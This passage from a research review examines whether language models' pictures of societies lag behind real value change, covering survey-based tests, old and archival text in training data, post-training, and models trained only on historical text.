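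A model that reproduced both steps correctly would score 1 in the right order and 0 in the wrong one. Subtracting the average of the two, 0.5, from the right-order score gives a timing signal of 0.5. Another model might show the country becoming a little more secular and a little more self-expressive in both periods. It would score 0.71 in either order, so its timing signal would be zero. Its agreement in direction would be fairly high, but its answers would give no information about when each change took place.

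Gemini's timing signal was 0.123 and Claude's was 0.085, though Claude's 95% interval barely excluded zero. GPT's signal of 0.049 could be due to chance, and Qwen's was almost exactly zero. Qwen moved the ten consistent countries farther than any other model, so its larger movements seem to come from the general trend. Even for Gemini, the shuffle reduced agreement only from 0.40 to 0.28.

The test is weak for 22 of the 36 countries it covers, because they have only two steps and so only one possible wrong order. In the 14 countries with three steps, the signals were larger and GPT's also became distinguishable from zero. But when the researchers instead removed the nine countries with missing survey questions, only Gemini's signal remained distinguishable from zero.

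Cosine similarity ignores the length of each step, so the shuffling test can only measure whether a model captures when a country changed direction. If a country moved in a straight line, slowly at first and then quickly, even a perfect model would get a timing signal of zero. Some of the weak results may therefore come from countries that kept moving in the same direction.

### Countries that turned back

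Reversals are a harder test because a model that follows the general trend will get them wrong. Six countries reversed direction, which makes 24 cases across the four models. Daryani and colleagues counted a reversal as reproduced if the model's path turned by at least 120 degrees at the right survey and covered at least half the real distance on either side of the turn.

Seven of the 24 cases had a sharp enough turn, and four met both criteria: Claude and GPT for Japan, GPT for Indonesia, and Gemini for Jordan. For Zimbabwe, Claude also turned 150 degrees at the right survey but covered only 19% of the distance. Qwen had no sharp turns.

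Seven sharp turns out of 24 is fewer than the eight expected by chance, since two steps in random directions form an angle of 120 degrees or more a third of the time. The distance requirement helps exclude small wobbles, but the cut-off at half is arbitrary. Claude's path for India turned by 162 degrees and covered 48% of the distance, just missing the cut-off. A cut-off of 40% would have raised the total from four to six.

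### What each study could miss

Saha and colleagues compare only the first and last surveys, so they can't detect a reversal in between. If opinion rose and then fell back, it would look stable, and a model that gave the same answer for both dates would appear to be right. The cultural map includes the dates in between, but it doesn't show the answers to individual questions.

If acceptance of homosexuality rises while trust in other people falls by the same amount on the common scale, a country's position on the self-expression axis doesn't change, and a model that missed both changes would get a perfect score. Trends do differ between questions. Jackson and Medvedev found that the spread between countries grew by 141% on homosexuality and by 42% on childhood obedience, but that countries had not grown further apart on 13 of the 40 questions they studied.

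Some researchers object to averaging answers. As *Clusters of cultures* explains, they argue that average scores are comparable across societies only if the questions mean the same thing in each. This is less of a problem when researchers follow one country, unless the questions' meaning changes over time. Signing a petition, for instance, may have meant something different before petitions moved online.

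Averaging does make a country's overall movement easier to see, because random errors on separate questions partly cancel out. The two studies tested no models in common and measured change in different ways, so their agreement is fairly strong evidence that models understate large changes. Their ratios aren't directly comparable, though. The lowest ratios in ChronoCulture come from the questions with the largest shifts, where a model that follows a general trend will understate the change most.

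### What naming a year does

If models had a usable record of how countries changed, naming a year should bring their answers closer to that year's survey. Saha and colleagues found that naming the year made almost no difference on average. It improved 20 to 44% of answers and worsened 25 to 44%, depending on the model and on whether the researchers named the older or the newer year. The rest were equally accurate, mostly because the model gave the same answer with and without the year.

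The exception was the older year when opinion had shifted very strongly, by at least 0.20. Naming that year reduced the error by 0.03 to 0.05 on average, which is small relative to the shift. In all six models, it helped roughly twice as often as it hurt, or more often. Naming the newer year barely helped, even after such a large shift.

The filter may make these results look slightly worse than they are. It keeps the questions where the undated answer was already close to some survey, so naming a year has less room to improve the answer. Naming the older year increased Llama's average error by about 0.008 with the filter and had practically no effect without it.

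Daryani and colleagues compared dated and undated answers only for the most recent survey. The average change ranged from 0.005 units worse for Claude to 0.009 better for GPT. They point out that giving a recent year and giving no year imply roughly the same period, so a large effect would have been surprising. Still, their result suggests that stating the date won't correct a model's outdated picture of a society.

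### The information may be there but unused

These results don't prove that the models lack the information. Daryani and colleagues acknowledge that it may be stored in a model's parameters in a form that a simple instruction doesn't retrieve.

Models connect some facts with dates. *Factual Knowledge in Language Models* (2025) tested models on pairs of statements that gave the same fact, one with a correct date and the other with an incorrect one. The five best models favoured the correct version in 72 to 83% of comparisons.

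Models can also encode a fact but fail to apply it. In *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026) told models to answer as if they knew nothing after a certain year, then asked whether a particular event from after that year had ever occurred. They used only events that the model could date correctly, so missing knowledge can't explain the wrong answers. With a plain instruction, Llama-3.3-70B, one of the models in ChronoCulture, correctly answered "no" 72% of the time. This rose to 90% when it first restated its cutoff and recalled relevant facts with their dates. Because the right answer was always "no", part of the gain could come from a greater tendency to give that answer.

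Another experiment suggests why a date in a prompt might have so little effect. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) told models that it was a different year, and the models then stated that year 94.6% of the time. The researchers also gave them phrases such as "In 1960 there" to continue, and checked the year at which the next verb switched from the past tense to the present or future. The switch matched the year the models had been given only 1.7% of the time. The instruction changed what the models stated about the date but not the patterns they had learned in pretraining. A model's picture of Canadian values may be just as hard to shift, though this is only an analogy, because telling a model that it is 1999 isn't the same as asking it about Canadians in 1999.

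Training can make a model's answers depend more on the date. *AI-Augmented Surveys* (2023) describes a system trained on American survey answers from 1972 to 2021, with the survey period as one of its inputs. It predicted opinions well for years whose answers the researchers had hidden. This shows that a model can learn a dated record of opinion from real survey results for other years, but it isn't evidence that ordinary models already have one.

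Both studies of cultural change told the models to return only numbers, so the models could not first write down what they recalled about the period. The studies also asked about each year in a separate prompt and never asked directly which way opinion had moved. A model might correctly state that Canadians have become more accepting of abortion and still give nearly the same percentages for 1999 and 2022. Having the model briefly describe what had changed, then give percentages for both years together, would show how much of the flattening comes from how researchers ask the question.

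## How does old text get into a recently trained model?

Much of the text a model learns from is years older than its knowledge cutoff. Crawlers copy old web pages along with new ones, developers combine crawls from many years, and some add digitised books and newspapers from before the web existed. Researchers have measured all of this fairly well, but they know much less about whether it affects the values a model attributes to a society.

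### From the web to the training data

Most developers start with Common Crawl, a non-profit archive of web pages. According to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026), the archive holds more than 300 billion pages and adds 3 to 5 billion every month. It leaves out pages that require a login, including much of social media, where a change in opinion might show up early.

Each crawl copies what is online at the time, including old pages. If someone argued on a forum in 2009 that mothers of small children shouldn't work, and the forum is still running, the argument can turn up in a crawl from 2024. Developers then pool the crawls. FineWeb-2, a public collection of text in more than 1,000 languages, combines 96 crawls from summer 2013 to April 2024, according to *EngGPT2* (2026), a report on a model trained on five of those languages.

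Developers try to remove repeated pages, but two versions of an article may differ in only a few figures. A filter that removes only exact copies keeps both versions, and one that also removes near-copies may keep the old version and delete the update. *TiC-LM* (2025) describes a dataset of 114 monthly English crawls from 2013 to 2024. It removes near-copies only within each month, because doing so across months could delete pages where a few key facts had changed.

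### Dating a model by the text it predicts best

Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, showed what these leftovers do to a model. Their method relies on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts a text. The model reads the text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to each possible next token. If p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities it gave to the n tokens that really came next, then:

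perplexity = exp( −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) ÷ n )

A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10. Lower perplexity means better prediction. A model trained on many copies of the 2019 version of an article usually predicts that version's wording and figures better than those of the 2023 version.

The researchers collected monthly versions of 5,000 of the most heavily edited Wikipedia articles, from April 2016 to April 2023. They measured each model's perplexity on the opening of every version and averaged the results by month, leaving out the most extreme values. The month with the lowest average is the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia.

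The method recovers a date that is already known. Three of the model families were trained on the Pile, a collection whose developers included a March 2020 copy of Wikipedia and gave it triple weight. These models' perplexity was lowest at March 2020.

The RedPajama model, by contrast, best fitted Wikipedia versions from mid-2019, although its developers had included a copy from March 2023. Cheng and colleagues searched its training data for texts that closely resembled Wikipedia articles and matched each one to the nearest monthly version. More than 80% were versions from before 2023, mostly from web crawls. That figure counts even a December 2022 version as old, so the fit to mid-2019 is better evidence that the model reflects old text.

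Old copies of a website's pages can enter a training dataset even when its developers exclude the site. The developers of the RefinedWeb dataset excluded wikipedia.org, but copies of its articles on other sites remained in the data. A model trained only on this dataset best fitted Wikipedia versions from around January 2020, although the crawls ran until February 2023.

### Newer models have older favourites

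van Adrichem and colleagues repeated the perplexity test on five newer models. They also recorded the year at which each model's verbs switched from the past tense to the present or future. The table shows four of the newer models and two older ones.

| Model | Knowledge cutoff | Wikipedia version it fits best | Year the tense switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX-20B | September 2020 | March 2020 | 2020 |
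| OLMo-7B | February or March 2023 | February or March 2020 | 2022 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | December 2023 | November 2020 | 2022 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | December 2023 | May 2019 | 2022 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | December 2023 | May 2019 | 2022 |
| OLMo 2 7B | December 2023 | September 2018 | 2024 |

The gap between the cutoff and the best-fitting version grew from six months to between three and five years. The exact months are unreliable, because two sizes of Llama 3.2 with the same cutoff differ by a year and a half, and Cheng and colleagues warn that the low point of the curve is often not sharp. But the gap is too large and too common to be a measurement error. All these models are now old, and developers may have since changed how they handle repeated pages.

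The tense test gives much later dates. Across 13 models, the switch from past to present or future tense came an average of 0.85 years from the cutoff, compared with 2.71 years for the best-fitting Wikipedia version. A model therefore doesn't have a single internal date. Llama 3.1, for example, predicts the 2019 version of Wikipedia best but writes about 2022 as the present or future and earlier years as the past. A plausible reason is that only recent writers refer to recent years in the past tense, so the switch tracks the newest text, whereas perplexity tracks the most common version.

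In two other papers, stated cutoffs are off by only months, in opposite directions. *NeoQA* (2025) tested GPT-4 Turbo, which has a stated cutoff of December 2023, on weekly news quizzes, and the model's accuracy fell sharply around March 2023. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that a model's knowledge can extend a few months past the stated date. Asking a model for its cutoff is also unreliable. According to *LLMLagBench* (2025), some models give a date that is too early and also make up events from long after their training ended.

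### Answering from 2019

Predicting old text well is different from giving old answers. In *Set the Clock*, Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues (2024) tested models' answers directly with 20,148 questions built from Wikipedia tables. The questions named no year, and each had at least five different correct answers between 2000 and 2023. They compared each model's answer with the correct answer for every year, scoring the overlap in words from 0 to 100.

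Llama 2 had a training cutoff of September 2022, but its answers best matched the correct answers for 2019. The largest version scored 17.2 against the answers for 2022 and 19.8 against those for 2021. Its score rose to 55.9 when the researchers compared each answer with whichever year fitted it best. This method inflates the score by allowing up to 24 chances per question, but the result suggests that many of the wrong answers had once been right.

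Some of the newer knowledge was already in the model. When the prompt stated the year 2022 and gave five examples with answers from that year, the score for 2022 rose from 17.2 to 27.4.

Zhao and colleagues suspect that people had not yet written as much online about recent events as they eventually would. By September 2022, people had been writing about the events of 2019 for more than three years, but about those of summer 2022 for only a few weeks. If they are right, a model's default answers would lag behind its cutoff even after developers removed every duplicate.

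### How much the year of the text matters

Pooling old and new crawls matters because web text changes over time. In *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026) studied three large collections that all begin with crawls from 2013 and end in 2022, 2024 and 2025. They found that topics, grammar, document length and meaning all drifted steadily away from the 2013 text, mostly in one direction.

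They then trained a separate small model on each year's text and tested it on every other year's. If L(s, t) is the prediction error of a model trained on year s and tested on year t, the cost of using the wrong year is:

excess error = L(s, t) − L(t, t)

This drop in performance grew smoothly with the number of years between training and testing. It was also larger when a model trained on older text had to predict newer text than the other way round. Models released to the public always have to handle text newer than their training data.

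The years here are crawl dates, so a page from 2009 in a 2024 crawl counts as 2024. Text sorted by the date of writing would probably differ more from year to year. Some of the drift is also unrelated to changes in society. In 2017, the number of websites in the collections doubled or tripled when Common Crawl widened its coverage.

Thomas and colleagues also found that signs of model-written text rose sharply after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Such text could be another way for old content to get into a new model's training data. A page that a model wrote in 2025 has a recent date, but its description of Canada may come from older text that the model was trained on. The researchers didn't examine what such pages contain.

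### Books and newspapers from before the web

Crawled pages can be at most a few decades old. Archival text is much older, and copyright law gives developers a reason to use it. *Common Corpus* (Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues, 2025) describes a growing legal risk in using modern text. The New York Times has sued OpenAI over its articles, a complaint forced the removal of a widely used collection of books, and by one estimate websites' terms of service now restrict 45% of a standard web dataset. Books and newspapers no longer carry this risk once their copyright expires, but by then they are old.

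Common Corpus contains about two trillion tokens of uncopyrighted or openly licensed text. Public domain books and newspapers make up 886 billion of them, or 44%. Most of these works are at least 80 years old, and many date from the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. American newspapers account for 199 billion tokens and French newspapers for 111 billion.

Harvard Library's scanned books are of a similar age. In *Institutional Books 1.0*, Cargnelutti, Brobston and colleagues (2025) released 983,004 volumes, containing 242 billion tokens, that they believed to be in the public domain. About 61% of the full collection of nearly 1.1 million volumes are dated between 1820 and 1920. Another 32% have no usable date, so the period accounts for 89% of the volumes with one. *Institutional Books* (2026) describes a cleaned version of the text, with 217 billion tokens, that is easier to use in training.

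These collections are small next to a modern training set. Langlais and colleagues say recent models are trained on 14 to 36 trillion tokens, so all 886 billion tokens of old books and newspapers would make up roughly 2 to 6% of the total. Few developers of leading models disclose what they train on, so the real share is unknown.

Langlais and colleagues recognised that the age of this material could affect a model's values. They write that cultural norms "have changed dramatically" and that training on such texts would reproduce harmful language, so they built a filter to find it. A filter like this can catch slurs and open hostility, but it would probably pass a 1910 newspaper column whose writer takes for granted that children should obey and wives should stay at home. Such assumptions matter more for how a model represents a society. Models trained only on historical text show the effect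 of such material on its own, but neither Langlais nor Cargnelutti and their colleagues measured how a small share of it affects a general model.

### Languages with little web text

Scripture is the main source for many smaller languages. *FineWeb2* (2025) covers 1,868 language-script pairs. In 1,320 of them, or about 70%, more than half of the documents come from websites associated with the Bible or Wikipedia, and in most cases the Bible accounts for the larger share.

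Models learn from this collection. *Apertus* (2025) kept only the better documents for 20 languages with plenty of text but sampled all the others at random, so the share of scripture in the smaller languages presumably stayed high.

An audit of another collection, an early version of MADLAD-400, found the same problem on a smaller scale. According to *Modeling the Sacred* (2024), the collection contained significant amounts of Bible text in 141 of 498 languages and text from Jehovah's Witnesses in 37. The auditors reported no significant amounts of Quran text. The two collections' figures aren't directly comparable, because "significant" is a looser standard than half of all documents.

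A translation of scripture may be recent, but its content is ancient and does not describe the society that speaks the language. *A Systematic Review of NLP for Ghanaian Languages* (2024) criticises researchers' reliance on scripture because its vocabulary is archaic and it reflects the outlook of one faith. Its emphasis on God and obedience also matches the traditional end of the cultural map. A model that learned a language mainly from the Bible might therefore describe that language's speakers as more traditional than they are, even if all the text was crawled last month.

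None of these papers tested that. The effect probably also depends on the language of the question. Someone who asks about Ghana in English will probably get an answer based mostly on English text, which contains a far smaller share of scripture.

### What post-training may add

Post-training uses much smaller but newer datasets, so it could bring a model's picture of a culture closer to the present. Liu and colleagues suggested that human raters have this effect, but didn't test it. A direct test would be to give a model the same survey questions before and after training it on human ratings.

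Post-training changes the year a model states. Before it, the OLMo 2 models gave inconsistent answers that averaged between 2011 and 2016, depending on the model and the stage of training. After instruction tuning, they answered 2023 every time. To find out why, van Adrichem and colleagues tuned a model on data in which they had shifted all the years by a fixed amount, such as 200 years into the future. The year the model stated shifted by almost exactly the same amount, but the year at which its verb tense switched mostly stayed near 2020. A correct answer about today's date therefore doesn't show that the rest of a model's knowledge is up to date.

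The evidence on facts gives Liu and colleagues' idea little support. Zhao and colleagues compared Llama 2 with Tülu 2, an instruction-tuned version of it. Against the answers for 2022, Tülu 2 scored 16.2 and Llama 2 scored 17.2, so ordinary tuning hadn't made the model's answers more up to date. Tuning can even make them less so. After Llama 2 was trained on Natural Questions, a set of questions and answers built some years earlier, its answers matched 2017 best. Neither comparison isolates the effect of human ratings, though, and *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* notes that ratings from after the cutoff can add a small amount of newer information.

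Post-training data may also contain too little about culture to change much. In *The Culture Funnel*, Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues (2026) used a language model to check 5.6 million training examples from ten datasets for explicit cultural content. Such content covers facts about a culture, social norms, preferences and biases, and mentions of things like food and holidays. The table shows one widely used dataset for each stage.

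| Stage | Share with cultural content | Share within humanities and arts |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 65.0% | 88.3% |
| Instruction tuning | 12.1% | 49.0% |
| Tuning on preferences | 17.9% | 35.7% |
| Tuning for reasoning | 0.8% | 26.0% |

The overall share drops steeply after pretraining, although it rises again between instruction tuning and preference tuning. Much of the drop comes from subject matter, since developers now fill their tuning data with mathematics and code. Subject matter probably doesn't explain all of it, because the share also falls within a single subject, as the last column shows (the last figure there rests on only 73 examples).

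Some of the drop comes from how Sahu and colleagues measured it. They labelled whole documents from pretraining but only the user's side of the tuning data, and a long document is more likely to mention something cultural. They also sampled most languages in the pretraining data equally, which gives small languages far more weight than they have in real training. People often disagreed with each other about the labels, and the model's labels often differed from the human majority's, especially in English.

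Developers can collect tuning data with more cultural content. In two datasets gathered from contributors in many countries, 68% and 50% of the content was cultural. Selecting such material from an ordinary dataset is less useful. When the researchers tuned a small model further on only the cultural part of their data, its accuracy rose by 0.2 percentage points on a test of social norms and fell by 5 points in mathematics. In a separate experiment, they kept all the data and added the labels, and accuracy on the norms test was 8 points higher than without them.

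If these findings hold for the data that leading developers use, most of a model's information about a society comes from pretraining, and post-training does little to correct it. The labels don't include dates, so the study can't show whether the cultural content that remains is newer. Even a small share of the data could have a large effect. For example, a few thousand ratings of answers about abortion could change how a model talks about it everywhere.

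### Outdated facts and outdated values

Most of the evidence concerns facts or the wording of encyclopaedia articles. It shows that models with cutoffs in 2022 and 2023 had learned from a lot of text from around 2019, and that Llama 2 answered from that period by default. Old pages contain old opinions as well as old facts, so a model's picture of a society could also be out of date, though not necessarily by the same number of years.

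Values could be more vulnerable to old data than facts are, because a model has fewer clues that text expressing values is out of date. When a country elects a new president, the old answer becomes wrong, and thousands of new pages give the new one. But if support for divorce rises from 50 to 60%, an argument against divorce from 2005 remains a fair example of what many people think, even though the proportions have changed.

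Naming a year in the prompt may also help with facts but not with values. A prompt with the year and a few examples recovered a good deal of Llama 2's newer factual knowledge, but Saha and colleagues found that naming the year made almost no difference on average to models' estimates of survey answers. Only the first prompt included examples, however, which may explain some of the difference.

Values also change slowly, which limits the error that a lag of a few years can cause. Suppose a country moves 0.15 units per decade across the cultural map. A model that described the country as it was four and a half years ago would be off by about 0.07 units. That is less than half the average error of the most accurate model that Daryani and colleagues tested, so this lag would be very hard to detect.

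Archival text could have a larger effect per word because it is so much older. If 5% of a model's training text came from around 1900, the average age of the text would rise by about six years. But a model doesn't simply average its training text. Prose from 1900 is easy to tell apart from modern prose, and the answer to a question in modern English about Canadians today probably draws mainly on modern text. Unless old text has far more influence than its share suggests, it can explain a portrait that is several years out of date but not one that looks decades old.

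## What does a model trained only on historical text show?

Several groups have trained language models entirely on text from before a chosen year. If old text can pass old values on to a model, the effect should be easiest to see in these models, because old text makes up all of their training data instead of the few per cent described in the previous section. The effect does seem to appear, but there is little evidence because researchers have mostly tested what these models know and how they write.

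### Keeping later text out

*A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion parameters trained on 54 billion tokens of English dated between 1700 and 1913. Almost 98% of the text comes from Harvard Library's scanned books, and the rest includes parliamentary debates, scientific papers and London court records. Libraries add newer text to the old books they keep, so the researchers also removed ownership stamps, catalogue numbers, editors' credits and web addresses.

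Modern text is harder to keep out of post-training, because ordinary instruction data comes from living people or modern models. Luo and colleagues built each answer from a document written before 1913. A program rejected any answer with a word that didn't appear in the source passage, except for a short list of allowed words such as "the" and "this". Anthropic's Claude wrote questions to fit the first 1,000 answers, and people checked them. The researchers then trained TypewriterLM to write questions, which gave them another 287,860 question-answer pairs.

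To look for leaks, they took 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025 from Wikipedia's timelines and used a measure related to perplexity to test how badly models predicted each event's description and year. For TypewriterLM and other historical models, the error starts to rise around the cutoff. For Llama 3.1, which was trained on text about events on both sides of that date, it stays roughly flat.

The researchers also asked the models to explain 1,744 of the events and give the year of each. The TypewriterLM version tuned on the larger set of questions got 6.2% of the events before 1913 fully right and 0.1% of the later ones. The 0.1% is weak evidence that little later information leaked into the training data, because a model that recalls so few of the earlier events would probably also fail to recall most of what had leaked. Luo and colleagues traced two leaked answers, about the founding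 of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the American Civil Rights Act of 1964, to long-running serials that the catalogue had dated by their first issue.

Dating is harder still when books carry no year of publication. Liu (2026), in *Lüshi-1840*, set out to train a Chinese model on text written before 1840, and dated many of the books by the first dynasty named in their opening lines. This method mistook the surname of Liang Qichao, a writer who died in 1929, for the sixth-century Liang dynasty. The resulting collection had very little text from between 1644 and 1840, but some from the twentieth century. Liu re-dated the books and trained a new model. An audit still found at least four books from after 1840. None of the tests on the model itself exposed this later material, so passing such tests does not prove that a model has learned only from historical text.

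In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a larger model with 13 billion parameters, trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. Their filter let some later text through, so talkie has learned about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. They tuned it on etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias, but then used Claude to judge its answers and hold practice conversations with it. They acknowledge that this brought in modern influence, and after the process a smaller version answered in listicles.

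Digital Humanities Now's *Editors' Choice* (2026) points out that not all of talkie's text dates from around 1930. Most of TypewriterLM's text dates from 1800 to 1900, so its outlook is probably more Victorian than its 1913 cutoff suggests.

### Moral judgements from before 1931

*Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring values. The researchers turned twelve questions from long-running opinion surveys into unfinished sentences, including one about a married woman taking a paid job when her husband can already support the household. Talkie completed each sentence with a one-word judgement and then gave a reason. The researchers repeated this 25 times per question and compared talkie's usual verdict with GPT-5.5's.

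The two models gave opposite answers to ten of the twelve questions. Talkie's answer described marriage between people of different races as "unsuccessful, because differences of race are hostile to harmony in marriage".

The figure of ten out of twelve probably overstates how much the models differ in general. The researchers chose contested moral questions, and they shortlisted some of them because American opinion had changed so much. GPT-5.5 often avoided taking a side, so they had to force it to choose. The models also differ in size and post-training, and it isn't clear how much modern tuning talkie had received. Yakura and colleagues describe it in one place as having no instruction tuning and in another as the tuned version, which Claude helped shape.

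They also checked talkie's verdicts against the oldest available polls. On five of the eight questions from Gallup, talkie leaned the same way as the public. Tossing a coin for each question would produce at least five matches 36% of the time, so this is very weak evidence that talkie represents public opinion. The polls also aren't an ideal standard, since they date from 1936 to 1969.

The survey tests in earlier sections had the model describe a population, while this test had it give its own judgment. A model could have old-fashioned opinions and still describe a society accurately, or the reverse.

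The other evidence on attitudes is less direct. Grigorian and Yaghoobian (2026), in *TIMECAPSULE*, trained a model with 1.2 billion parameters on 136,302 mostly British documents from 1800 to 1875 and compared how closely it associates fifty terms connected with empire and civilisation. "Progress" falls near "dominion", "conquest" and "missionary". In BERT, a model trained on modern text, it falls near "improvement", "invention" and "machine". The difference fits what historians would expect of Victorian writing. But word associations don't establish an opinion, because a pamphlet condemning conquest carried out in the name of progress would also link "progress" with "conquest".

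TimeCapsule is also a weak model. In the test by Luo and colleagues, it got no event from before its cutoff fully right. When Grigorian and Yaghoobian prompted it with the word "computer", it described an enlarged, infected lung. They interpret this as a Victorian chain of associations from calculation to mortality statistics to disease. They may be right, but a model this weak could also have produced that description by chance.

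*ProgressGym* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents a much broader test of values, with 5,104 questions grouped into 19 dimensions of morality and worldview. The test was applied to models for each century from the thirteenth to the twenty-first. These models were made by training Llama 3 further on each century's text, so they aren't purely historical, because Llama 3 had already learned from the modern web. The paper's clearest historical pattern comes from the texts themselves, where religious content peaks in the sixteenth century, around the Reformation, and drops sharply after the seventeenth.

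In *History LLMs*, Göttlich, Loibner and Voth say that their historical models, Ranke-4B, reproduce the moral judgements of their period more reliably than modern models with historical prompts, but the article gives no figures for this. Luo and colleagues tested only knowledge, language ability and style, and warn that social values from after 1913 would be hard to detect if they had leaked in. Apart from the few questions Yakura and colleagues asked, none of these papers reports a systematic test of a purely historical model's attitudes to women, race or religion.

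### Asking a present-day model to speak for the past

A model trained on modern text can make the opposite mistake and attribute today's assumptions to people in the past. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens, 2025) tested this with books published between 1905 and 1914. The researchers gave GPT-4o a passage, told it the date and asked it to continue in the same style. They also trained a small model, GPT-1914, only on books from 1880 to 1914. Another program then estimated when each continuation appeared to have been written.

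The estimated dates for GPT-1914's continuations closely matched those for the real books, while GPT-4o's peaked in the twenty-first century. Giving GPT-4o twenty examples instead of one didn't help. But after GPT-4o-mini was trained further on about two thousand period passages, the estimated dates for its writing were also close to those for the real books.

People were harder to fool. The researchers chose 250 passages on subjects that people understand differently today. One was about beriberi, which many writers at the time blamed on a fungus instead of a poor diet. Other passages differed from modern writing in attitude, such as descriptions of foreign places that included generalisations about race. Expert readers tried to pick the real passage from an unlabelled set that also had three written by models. They chose correctly 56% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. They picked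 the specially trained model 30% of the time, GPT-4o 10% and the ordinary GPT-4o-mini 4%.

This shows that the models' writing differed from real writing of the period, but not how much of the difference came from values, because the researchers didn't score facts, style and attitudes separately. Attitudes were especially hard to judge. In an earlier trial, experts rating whether single passages were plausible for 1914 had to decide how ethnocentric a passage should be.

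Newer models are much better at this. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 866 questions from 187 English-language texts published between 1831 and 1930. Each question comes with a description of who would have answered it. One asks how central the British politician Thomas Macaulay was to Western education in India, and the model has to answer as Baman Das Basu, an Indian nationalist historian writing in 1922. Basu's real answer was that Indians had taken the lead before Macaulay. One wrong answer comes from an 1882 colonial commission's report that gave Macaulay the credit, and a model that only imitated the language of the period could easily choose it.

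When the researchers could see the probabilities a model assigned, they checked whether the real answer was more probable than the wrong ones. They also had models write their own answers, which Claude compared with the real ones. The table shows scores for the written answers, out of 100. On the writing tasks, a genuine answer from the period would average about 90. The last column shows a separate program's estimate of how many years too modern the style was, on average.

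| Model | Filling in missing text | Writing a passage | Facts and reasoning | Years too modern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024) | 35.0 | 26.0 | 65.0 | 79 |
| GPT-4.1 | 65.6 | 44.0 | 68.9 | 28 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 93.0 | 71.4 | 96.1 | 4 |
| talkie, tuned | 6.3 | 32.9 | 22.6 | 13 |

GPT-6 Astra scores higher than Talkie, the model trained only on old text, on every measure, including style. Talkie's writing can sound old without matching the style of the right decade.

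The untuned talkie ranked first when models were compared by their internal probabilities. It gave the real answer the highest probability in 39.5% of the questions with missing text, compared with 18.2% for a twin that Levine and colleagues trained on web text. This is the cleanest comparison available because the two models have the same design and used the same amount of computing. It suggests that talkie's probabilities better reflect the writing of the period, even though talkie is worse at following instructions. For long answers, however, much of the advantage could come from style.

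Underwood and colleagues found that the best models' remaining errors exaggerate how much old writing departs from modern norms. For example, characters say "thee" and "thou" where they shouldn't, and women are excessively pious. A present-day model can therefore portray the past as either too modern or too old-fashioned. If models also exaggerate how traditional present-day societies are, the result would look like an effect of old data even though old data didn't cause it.

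### Whose outlook an archive preserves

Even a historical model that reproduced its training text perfectly would represent only the people whose words reached that text. To be included, a person had to be able to write, find a publisher or an official to record their words, and have the result survive in a library that later scanned it. Each step favoured the educated and well connected.

Parliamentary and legal documents make up 37% of TimeCapsule's training texts, and no woman could sit in Parliament at the time. Masculine pronouns outnumber feminine ones by five to one, partly because Victorian writers used "he" for people in general. India appears more often than any European country except England and France, but largely as a place that Britons governed, traded with or tried to convert. TypewriterLM's text comes mostly from Harvard's collection, with an emphasis on American publications.

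Careful selection of texts can help only up to a point. For Chronologic, the researchers sought out books by women, the autobiography of a formerly enslaved man, and English-language books from cities such as Bombay, Dublin and Tokyo. But they say that published writing still mainly reflects elite experience, and that a model of people picked at random from the streets of 1850 would need a very different test. Göttlich and colleagues report a related argument from a workshop they organised, that these models could reproduce colonial hierarchies because the survival, digitisation and language coverage of texts are uneven.

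A model can therefore represent an archive accurately without accurately representing the society that produced it. Talkie's answer about interracial marriage is evidence of what people published before 1931. Most people may have held the same view, but the model's answer can't establish that.

People may draw the stronger conclusion anyway. In an experiment, Yakura and colleagues asked 240 British and American participants how much people a hundred years ago had valued being kind, honest and good. Among those who then spent about twenty minutes on tasks and conversations with talkie, the average rating fell from 5.49 to 4.66 on a seven-point scale. Among those who used GPT-5.5 instead, it fell from 5.54 to 5.39. The researchers warn that talkie doesn't represent what people in 1930 believed.

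### How much old text would it take?

The largest unknown is how a model's values change with the share of old text in its training data, which none of these studies measures. Talkie learned almost entirely from old text and its twin from the web. An ordinary model falls in between, with perhaps a few per cent of its text from old books and newspapers. Qiu and colleagues come closest to testing this by adding old text to a modern model, but they vary the century of the text instead of the amount.

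The simplest assumption is that each text counts in proportion to its share. Suppose that a web-trained model approved of married women's paid work 80% of the time and an archive-trained model 20% of the time. A model with 5% old text would then approve 77% of the time:

0.95 × 80 + 0.05 × 20 = 77

A shift of three points would be hard to detect, because rewording the instructions can move a model's answers by more than that.

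The real effect could well be smaller if models answer modern questions mainly from what they learned in modern text. One result suggests that style matters. Luo and colleagues rewrote a set of everyday reasoning questions in 1800s prose, and TypewriterLM's accuracy rose from 36% to 40%, while the accuracy of Qwen3-4B, a modern model, fell from 66% to 54%. The effect could also be larger than proportional where modern text is scarce, as it is for many smaller languages.

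Liu trained three small models of the same design on different collections of text and found that adding later court records made events after 1840 less surprising to the model. Researchers could test values directly with a similar, fairly simple experiment, training copies of one model on 0, 1, 5 and 20% old text and giving each the same survey questions. talkie-lm's *talkie 13b* comes with a web-trained twin for controlled comparisons, which already provides one end of that scale.

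## Does text written by emigrants make a model's picture of their homeland older?

A web page written last month can describe a society as it was decades ago if its author left long ago. Someone who moved from Bangalore to Chicago in 1985 might write in Kannada today about the family life they grew up with, and the page's date would not show that the description is old. Diaspora text is text by emigrants and their descendants that is about their homeland or in its language. It could make a model's picture of the homeland older even if developers used only recent web crawls.

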